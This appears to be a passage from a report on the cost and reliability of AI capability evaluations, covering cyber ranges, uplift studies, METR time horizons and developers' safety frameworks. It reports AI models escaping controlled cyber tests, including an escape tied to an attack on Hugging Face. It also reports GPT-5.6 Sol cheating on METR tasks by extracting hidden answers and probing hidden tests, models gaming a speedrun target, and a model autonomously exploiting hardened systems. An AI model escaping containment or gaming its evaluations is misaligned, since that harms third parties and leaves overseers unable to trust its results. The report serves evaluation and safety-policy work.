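Successful attempts are cheaper than average because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while failed attempts run to the limit. On the network task, most of the money went on failures. If every success came within the first $10, an attacker who gave up at $10 would pay at most $10 / 0.0416, or about $240, per success instead of $965. Cost per success is high when the limit is very low, since almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens go mainly to attempts that will fail anyway. The evaluator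 can plot this curve to find a sensible limit.

Cost per success is easy to calculate but hard to estimate precisely. If the 4.16% success rate on the network task came from 1 success in 24 attempts, which would fit the figure, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.7% to 20%, and the cost per success could be anywhere between about $200 and $5,400. If a model never succeeds, the measure is undefined, and Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluator spent before giving up. A task still unsolved after $10,000 of tokens is much better evidence of a limit on the model's ability than one abandoned after $2.

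Models can also rank differently when compared by cost per success. The security company XBOW found Mythos Preview exceptionally precise at detecting vulnerabilities, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. But a cheaper agent based on GPT-5.5, when given more time, often did as well or better for less money.

The measure suits criminals who attack many targets and lose little when an attempt fails. It is less useful for a spy agency with one well-guarded target, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders and lead them to block the way in. For the agency, the chance of success on the first few attempts matters more. Prices also fall, and an attack that costs $500 today might cost $50 next year, so evaluators should report tokens as well as dollars.

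### Realism and saturation

Zero Energy was AISI's answer to the criticism that The Last Ones had no defences. It had automatic protection software on its machines and tighter controls on administrators' accounts. But no security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded to the attack. One of Windows' security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users.

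A set-up mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. The 23 successes therefore show what the models can do from a foothold inside the network, not that they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

Other features of the test could make the result too low. AISI says that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might improve performance, and calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could get the released versions to do.

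Evaluators don't agree on how to define a well-defended target either. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets", whereas AISI reported that the same model had compromised a hardened network every time. Both can be right if the targets differed. The definition matters because novel attacks on hardened targets are one way to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber ability. Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI's findings supported a Critical designation for both Astra models.

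Saturation has hidden large differences between models. In Irregular's single-skill tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in two categories where GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached 94% and 85%, and the two models scored 52% and 51% on evading detection. A developer with only these scores might have seen a modest improvement, but on Zero Energy one model succeeded in every completed run and the other in none.

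The Zero Energy result was useful despite its limits, because it surprised the people who built the range and affected advice to others. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said it did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks without human help. He told organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The test used a few thousand dollars of tokens, on top of the cost of building the range.

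### How much a model helps an attacker

The tests described so far measure what a model does alone. A developer may also want to know how much the model helps a person who lacks the skill to attack a network, or who has some skill and wants to work faster. Measuring this requires a human-uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. Suppose people succeed 5% of the time without the model, the model alone 20%, and people with the model 25%. Access to the model has multiplied people's success rate by five, but most of that improvement could come from people letting the model do the work. Comparing 25% with the model's 20% gives a better idea of what the human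 adds.

Vaccaro and colleagues want these studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% would take about 80 people per group. If each person works eight hours at $15 an hour, paying the 160 participants would cost about $19,000. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 710 people per group and cost about $170,000. People with security training would charge more. Vaccaro and colleagues also say that large studies of this kind can take months to plan, run and analyse.

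Participants therefore cost more in a cyber study, where they spend a working day, than in a persuasion study, where they typically spend 14 minutes. Cost comparisons usually set persuasion tests that use people against cyber tests that don't. But a cyber test that measures how much a model helps a human attacker also needs participants, and it probably costs more than a persuasion test.

The results of such a study can quickly go out of date, as RAND found. Its participants had up to eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, but the chatbots gave them no statistically significant advantage, and hardly anyone solved the harder tasks. RAND then gave the same tasks to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model carry out work on a computer, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each task in under an hour with simple instructions and minimal supervision, at a total cost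 of less than $20.

If a model can complete a task alone, anyone who can install and start a version without effective safeguards can complete it too. A high solo score is enough to show that the model would help a novice, so a study of people using the model (an uplift study) would add little. A low solo score doesn't show that the model wouldn't help, because a person might supply the step on which it gets stuck. Uplift studies are therefore most valuable for tasks that models can nearly do. AISI did not measure this kind of help in its Zero Energy tests.

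A cheaper option is for an expert to work through a hard task with the model and note how many hints the model needs. Ghanem described AISI doing this in early 2025. This produces a judgement rather than a number, but can show within days whether a larger study would be worthwhile. By then, his team had cut back on trials of AI-assisted fraud and deceptive emails. It considered those risks real but already well documented, and thought its skills would be more useful elsewhere.

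### Containment

Unlike a persuasion study, which can harm its participants, a cyber test can harm people who have nothing to do with it. CSIS reports that, besides the escape that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, other advanced models got out of controlled cyber tests that year. It also reports that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the attack, fixed the immediate faults and resumed training.

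Evaluators have to pay for isolation, monitoring and someone who can stop a run at any hour. The fixed cost of a range covers part of this, since the five months of work on Zero Energy included securing it. AISI also ran the test without internet access. Such isolation makes a test safer but makes it harder to include the cloud services most organisations depend on, so evaluators may have to give up some realism.

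The remaining risk of an escape adds to the expected cost of testing. As a hypothetical example, if a round of testing had a 1 in 500 chance of causing an escape that did $20 million of damage, the expected loss would be $40,000, or four times the token bill for the suite of 100 tasks. Halving that chance would be worth up to $20,000. An escape can also force an evaluator to suspend testing while engineers find the fault, so a developer waiting for the results has to postpone its decision or make it without them.

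## Autonomy tests based on human working time

Software scores most autonomy tests, but to compare a model with skilled people, evaluators must recruit, pay and time those people. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure based on such comparisons, the time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. METR has since added tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure it was using in mid-2026:

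1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
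5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If t is the length of a task and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × log₂(h / t)))

β measures how steeply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average of roughly 0.6.

Take a model with a time horizon of 2 hours. An 8-hour task is two doublings longer, so the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(0.6 × 2)), or 23%. The same formula gives the other values:

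| Length of task for a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The curve crosses 80% at about 24 minutes, so this model's 80% time horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

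A time horizon of 2 hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The model succeeds about half the time across 2-hour tasks as a group, but its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. As with a cyber suite, a more precise estimate therefore needs more tasks, and each new task needs its own human working times.

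### What the human baselines cost

A human baseline is a timed attempt at a task by a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues used just over 800 baselines, which took 2,529 hours in total. The participants were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average.

Nearly all those hours went into 558 attempts at the longer tasks, because the other 249 attempts were at tasks lasting 30 seconds or less. Only the 286 successful attempts at the longer tasks produced usable completion times, so each one took almost 9 hours of paid work to obtain.

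In a later study, METR assumes a wage of $150 an hour for a junior AI researcher. At that rate, the 2,529 hours would cost about $380,000, and at half that rate, about $190,000. Neither figure includes the cost of writing the tasks or recruiting the people. The researchers also had to estimate the length of 21 tasks that had no baseline.

The baselines are a fixed cost because METR can use the same times for every later model. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR results for 26 models. Spread over that number, $380,000 comes to about $15,000 per model.

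### What each new model costs

METR first sets up access to the model and works on elicitation with a small set of practice tasks. It then runs about 1,000 attempts at the main tasks. These should take about a day, but the infrastructure often breaks, or a task turns out to need repair. Software and staff look for attempts in which the model may have cheated, and several people review each suspicious one. METR says the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

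The model's own work is fairly cheap. The AI safety group Redwood Research estimates that the best models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. This table applies that figure to METR's procedure. It uses invented figures for the average task length and the number of staff, and assumes everyone earns $150 an hour.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per model |
| --- | --- | --- |
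| Share of the human baselines | $380,000 over 26 models | $15,000 |
| Model attempts | 1,000 attempts at tasks averaging 3 hours for a person | $13,500 |
| Staff | Two people for two weeks | $24,000 |
| Total | | $52,500 |

On these assumptions, almost three-quarters of the money pays for human labour. Only the $13,500 is directly comparable with the earlier figures of $10,000 for a cyber suite and $1,750 to $44,000 for participants in a persuasion study, because those figures also exclude staff time.

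A more thorough test costs far more. In 2024, METR published an example protocol for testing whether a model could carry out harmful tasks from start to finish without human help. METR wanted a small team to be able to run the tests in about a month for a few million dollars, which it considered relatively cheap compared with training a leading model.

Two requirements help explain the higher price. Someone has to read every attempt that scores below full marks to check whether the model lacked the ability or the test was faulty. Each attempt also needs a computing allowance of at least twice what a person's labour would cost, which is $2,400 for an 8-hour task at $150 an hour. Six attempts at each of 30 such tasks could cost $432,000 if every attempt used its full allowance, compared with about $6,500 at Redwood's 3% of labour cost. As in cyber tests, a smaller allowance saves money, but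 the results may understate what the model can do.

### When a model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) found that the pass criteria for its tasks weren't precise enough to deal with cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even though programs score the tasks and the criteria look as precise as those of a hacking task with a hidden flag. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate answers containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

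The model's time horizon depended mainly on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The upper limit is more than five working years because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that, under the standard rule, the model was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview.

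There are arguments for each rule. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly, but counting it as a success treats finding a flaw in the test as equivalent to doing the work. A developer that had promised to act at a time horizon of 40 hours would have cleared the model under the standard rule but acted under either of the other two.

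METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, so the time horizon contributed little to the judgement. The test did provide evidence about the model's tendency to cheat, although METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often models cheat.

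### When models outgrow the tasks

To place a model on the curve, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite in early 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

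In May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart. It reported the model's horizon only as at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above that were unreliable on the current tasks. The 80% horizon should remain measurable for somewhat longer as models improve, because it depends more on shorter tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours, read from METR's chart.

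A short measured horizon used to be enough to settle a decision. In its 2024 protocol, METR judged a model with a horizon below one hour unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if its developer scaled it up fourfold. OpenAI's o3 passed that mark in 2025 with a horizon of 110 minutes. Developers now need to distinguish between long horizons, where the tests are weakest.

METR published new results in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*,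 Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, and so does the cost of timing a person on a task at the limit of what models can do. One attempt at a 40-hour task costs $6,000 at $150 an hour. If half the attempts fail, as in the original study, each usable completion time costs $12,000, and collecting three for each of 20 tasks would cost $720,000. A year later, the equivalent tasks would take 400 hours, so the same measurements would cost $7.2 million, and each attempt would take ten weeks of full-time work.

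Evaluators can estimate how long a task takes people without timing anyone, but then the time horizon depends on their guesses. They could also time people on parts of a long task, but that would miss the difficulty of coordinating the whole project.

Open-ended tasks also bring back the expense of human scoring, which automatic scoring had removed. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged that none of the designs was useful. Because experts have to assess every answer of this kind, the cost of testing one more model becomes more like that of a persuasion study, except that experts are paid more than the study's participants.

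### How reliable human time is as a measure

METR's average completion times leave out people who fail. If three people finish a task in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours, and a fourth person who gives up after 10 hours doesn't change it. If that person had carried on and finished in 16 hours, the mean would have been 5.7 hours.

When ErnestScribbler (2026) tried to correct for this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, taking failed attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

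Kwa and colleagues were also more confident in the trend than in any one model's time horizon. A task that is unusually easy for models, given how long it takes people, tends to raise all the models' scores together. Time horizons are therefore better for judging how fast models are improving than for deciding whether one model has passed a fixed number of hours.

Even equal multiples of human time don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes much more easily than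 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The choice of people to time matters even more. In a small experiment on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained the code, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR bases its results on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR itself compares its 2-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in 2 hours.

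### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. They differ from ordinary work in ways that the paper itself lists and Witkin quotes. For example, the tasks involve no other people or AI agents, few limit the resources a model can use, and few punish a single mistake.

Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as novelty and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. In later work, METR found that scores dropped substantially when it judged results as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, which may accept code that a colleague would send back.

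AI companies have started to publish figures from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 13%. Success rates varied widely with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

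A logistic curve through the two October figures crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours, while The Information reports a working week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. The gap may be partly due to whose working time is estimated. If OpenAI's estimates refer to experienced researchers, and a contractor would take 5 to 18 times as long, 2.2 hours becomes 11 to 40 hours, which matches a working week only at the top of the range.

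Naam sees a larger gap at the 80% level. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. The horizons he extrapolates from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer. The exact ratios are uncertain because he uses an extrapolation rather than METR's measurements of the same models. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also reports a shortfall. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

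The best measure for a developer to use depends on the danger it is worried about. A stolen or escaped model would work on unfamiliar systems, much like a new contractor, so METR's times may suit that case reasonably well. If the question is whether AI could take over a company's own research, the researchers' times and standards are more relevant.

Evaluators can also study that question from inside the company. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that progress there, measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Their time would cost about $264,000 at $150 an hour and 40 hours a week each. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the conclusion as they could with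 results from a public set of tasks.

### The expenditure horizon

A time horizon leaves out the model's costs and scores each attempt only as a pass or a fail. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure, the expenditure horizon, that avoids both problems for tasks where the aim is to improve a number. It is the budget at which a model and a person achieve the same improvement. This budget is in dollars and covers wages, the cost of running the model and computing time for experiments. Models tend to achieve more than people on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

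METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. METR interviewed two of the most successful contestants and had a model estimate how much work each record took. METR's final estimate was about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1% improvement.

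Six models then worked alone on improving a recent record, with budgets of up to $10,000 per run. Claude Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of $3,300. It improved the record by about 1.3%, as much as a person would expect to achieve with that sum at $2,500 for each 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of human cost:

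| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR says the ranking of the two models is roughly the same throughout, but it reverses under the lowest assumption. A developer could still compare models at one agreed human cost, as long as it didn't treat the dollar figure as a precise measure of ability.

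This approach shifts the cost of testing from people to computers. Contestants had already put in an estimated 1,650 hours, worth about $250,000, so METR didn't have to pay anyone to produce a baseline. But six runs at the full budget would cost $60,000, and experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better set-up would cut that share. A continuous score also gives more information per run than a pass or fail, so evaluators need fewer runs to tell two models apart.

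People still had to check the results. METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times, because random variation in training time made some look real when they weren't. The contest's maintainer then reviewed the changes made by the two best models and judged about 70% good enough to accept. Some of the rest exploited the exact target, for example by stopping training as soon as the model being trained reached it.

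The measure also works only for problems with steady progress, a record of human effort and a result that is easy to verify, which rules out much of AI research and all of self-replication. It covers models working alone, although a researcher with an AI assistant might do better than either a model or a person alone. If models stop falling behind people on large budgets, the two curves will no longer cross and the expenditure horizon will be undefined. METR would then compare what each extra dollar buys from a model and from a person.

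## Capability thresholds and what developers do when one is crossed

A test is most useful to a developer that has already decided how it would respond to each result. The largest AI companies have published some of these decisions in documents usually called safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities a company tests for, set capability thresholds for them, and describe the safeguards the company will add when a model crosses one. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks only partly support the common view that thresholds for persuasion are vaguer than those for cyber and autonomy.

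### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, graded risk from low to critical in several categories, including persuasion. OpenAI planned to report the grades before and after safeguards. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model would have been graded critical for persuasion if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had said it would not release a model whose risk was above medium, so a persuasion grade above medium could, in principle, have stopped a release.

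The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three Tracked Categories, which the company monitors most closely: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also has five Research Categories, for which OpenAI is still working out the threats and the tests. Persuasion is in neither group. OpenAI said it would address it through its Model Spec (public rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

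OpenAI still studies how persuasive its models are, but the framework no longer requires the company to act on the results, however alarming they are.

The new version gives five criteria for tracking a capability:

1. **Plausible.** There is a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** Tests can measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
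4. **Net new.** The tools of 2021 would not have allowed the same harm at the same scale, at the same cost or by the same kind of attacker.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI says that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but doesn't say which criteria they fail. The same sentence refers to its definition of severe harm, so severity was probably the main obstacle. Because OpenAI doesn't mention measurability, the removal of persuasion is poor evidence that OpenAI found it too hard to measure.

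Harm has to be very large to count as severe. If fraudsters using a model took $10,000 from each victim, they would need 10 million victims to do even $100 billion of damage.

Persuasion might also fail OpenAI's other criteria. Propagandists ran influence operations long before 2021, although a model that made them much cheaper could count as new under OpenAI's wording. Opinions usually shift slowly and can shift back, but a country can't easily undo an election result. On measurability, persuasion experiments give precise averages, but their low stakes and paid participants make it doubtful that the results closely track severe harm. Cyber ranges without defenders raise a similar doubt, yet OpenAI still tracks cyber.

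Fortune reports that several experts praised the new framework's clearer risk categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concerns. thezvi accepted OpenAI's point that many persuasion risks need a response from society, but argued that the company should still track them itself.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It doesn't appear to have published a new version yet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes its safeguards for research, internal use and public release but doesn't set new thresholds.

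OpenAI has updated the Model Spec, which it relies on to address persuasion. Under the October 2026 version, models should help users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI also said its current models don't yet fully follow the new version.

### Google's manipulation threshold

Google, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and kept it in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably be expected to result in additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

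Before running a test, an evaluator would have to choose the contexts, decide how large a change counts as substantial, and estimate how much harm would follow from it. Akbulut and colleagues' studies of finance, health and policy decisions suggest how Google DeepMind might do some of this. They compared Gemini with information cards, which suits the framework because Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. But Gemini beat the cards on some outcomes and not on others, and the framework has no rule for combining such results.

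The consequences of a worrying result are clearer:

1. Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations before it first releases a new frontier model.
2. If the model reaches an alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the capability threshold. Google chooses the alert threshold to give warning in time, and can base it on test scores, expert opinion or other evidence.
3. Google draws up a response plan. This usually means adding safeguards, but if the model is still far from the capability threshold and the risk is acceptable, Google may just adjust the alert.
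4. If the model has reached the capability threshold, Google releases it only after an internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. That body reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the release is safe enough.

Google also recommends a level of security to stop thieves from copying the model. It recommends the same level for manipulation as for cyber. It doesn't recommend a higher level for manipulation because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse.

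A persuasion result can therefore affect a Gemini release much as a cyber result can. It may have less effect if a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because Google considers the risk added by its own release to be lower in that case. OpenAI has a similar exception for its tracked categories, but only if relaxing its safeguards doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk and those safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's.

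### How precise the cyber and autonomy thresholds are

Thresholds for cyber and AI research also leave a lot to judgement. This table paraphrases the main ones from the two companies' frameworks.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the wording leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High cyber | Automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | How well defended a target must be |
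| OpenAI, Critical cyber | Without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems; or, given only a goal, plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets | How many systems count as many, and what counts as novel |
| OpenAI, High self-improvement | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | How to measure the help |
| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | Fully automate AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months | What counts as superhuman |
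| Google, cyber | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | How much help and how much harm |
| Google, manipulation | Change beliefs and behaviour enough in high-stakes contexts to add expected harm on a severe scale | How large a change, in which contexts, and how much harm |
| Google, research automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | How to compare the quality of the work |

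Google's cyber threshold is no more precise than its manipulation threshold. OpenAI's thresholds are more specific, but a test score isn't enough to show whether a model has crossed them. AISI and Irregular got opposite results when they tested GPT-6 Astra on hardened targets, and deciding which result matters for "reasonably hardened targets" means judging how closely each test resembles a real organisation.

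The fivefold speed-up has the clearest number in the table, but OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. AI research would already have been moving five times as fast for months before the company could confirm the speed-up.

The link between autonomy tests and action is even weaker. OpenAI has no threshold for long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It treats both long-range autonomy and autonomous replication as Research Categories because it considers the threats too poorly understood to track. A time horizon of 40 hours would therefore not cross any OpenAI threshold by itself, although it could be evidence about self-improvement.

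Autonomy results matter more once a model reaches the High or Critical level in a Tracked Category. OpenAI then requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment. The company could argue in that report that the model isn't capable of causing severe harm by itself. A low autonomy score would support that argument, but if the score were high, the company would have to rely on other safeguards.

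OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy also includes social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or help. The framework therefore still covers part of what a persuasion test measures, as one of the skills an autonomous attacker might need.

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the cyber thresholds in particular, because cyber is the only category in which reaching the High level triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model below High in cyber can be dangerous in other ways without triggering those safeguards.

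Companies could avoid some of these arguments by using a numerical threshold. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026). On OpenAI's internal data, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki says major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once this figure fell below 0.8, and he expects more at about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models.

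Developers could check a perplexity limit cheaply and without asking experts what "hardened" means. But Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to particular tasks, and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Different developers also measure perplexity on different data. The limit would be precise, but it wouldn't show whether a model was dangerous at hacking, persuasion or anything else.

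### Scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI divides its capability tests into two kinds. Scalable evaluations are automated, and OpenAI runs them on every model the framework covers before release. Each has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Deep dives are slower investigations that check the results of the scalable evaluations. They can include attacks led by human experts, outside evaluations and laboratory studies. OpenAI introduced the split because it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up.

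The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. It also considers how reliable the tests were, so a score above or below an indicative threshold doesn't decide the matter by itself. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

This resembles the screening plans in which a cheap automated test determines whether a human study is worth paying for, and it has the same weakness. If every score is below its indicative threshold, the group may stop there, and a dangerous model that the automated tests missed would never get a deep dive. OpenAI reduces this risk by testing versions of the model that almost never refuse and by treating each result as a lower limit on what the model can do.

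Persuasion could be tested the same way, with simulated participants as the scalable evaluation and a study of real people as the deep dive. OpenAI's examples of deep dives include laboratory biology experiments, which also take people, money and time, so the expense of human participants does not by itself explain why persuasion has no category. The scalable evaluation would be harder to get right, because nobody has shown that simulated participants rank the strongest persuaders as real people would.

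### How a cyber finding changed the release of GPT-6 Astra

The release of GPT-6 Astra shows what a company does when a model crosses its highest threshold. OpenAI described the events in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had concluded | What it did |
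| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cyber | Paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules, and monitored all uses in which the model acted as an agent |
| 18 August | The risks of training and testing such models internally had grown | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
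| 28 August | New security requirements were in place for that run | Restarted it |
| 1 September | Astra had reached the Critical level | Limited its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers |
| 3 September | The safeguards were sufficient | Released Astra, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) |

OpenAI took the first steps within a day of its preliminary finding, 25 days before it was sure. In the worked example, safeguards cost 5 and prevent a loss of 100, so they are worth adding once the probability of danger exceeds 5%. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger for a response that costs this little compared with the loss, but it would be a poor trigger for one that cost 50.

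Automated tests alone did not settle the final designation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known vulnerabilities. But the Critical threshold concerns unknown vulnerabilities, and OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported.

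Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It combined newly discovered flaws to break out of the browser and run commands on the computer. On the operating system, it started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control. These results match the threshold's wording much more closely than a perfect score on known vulnerabilities does.

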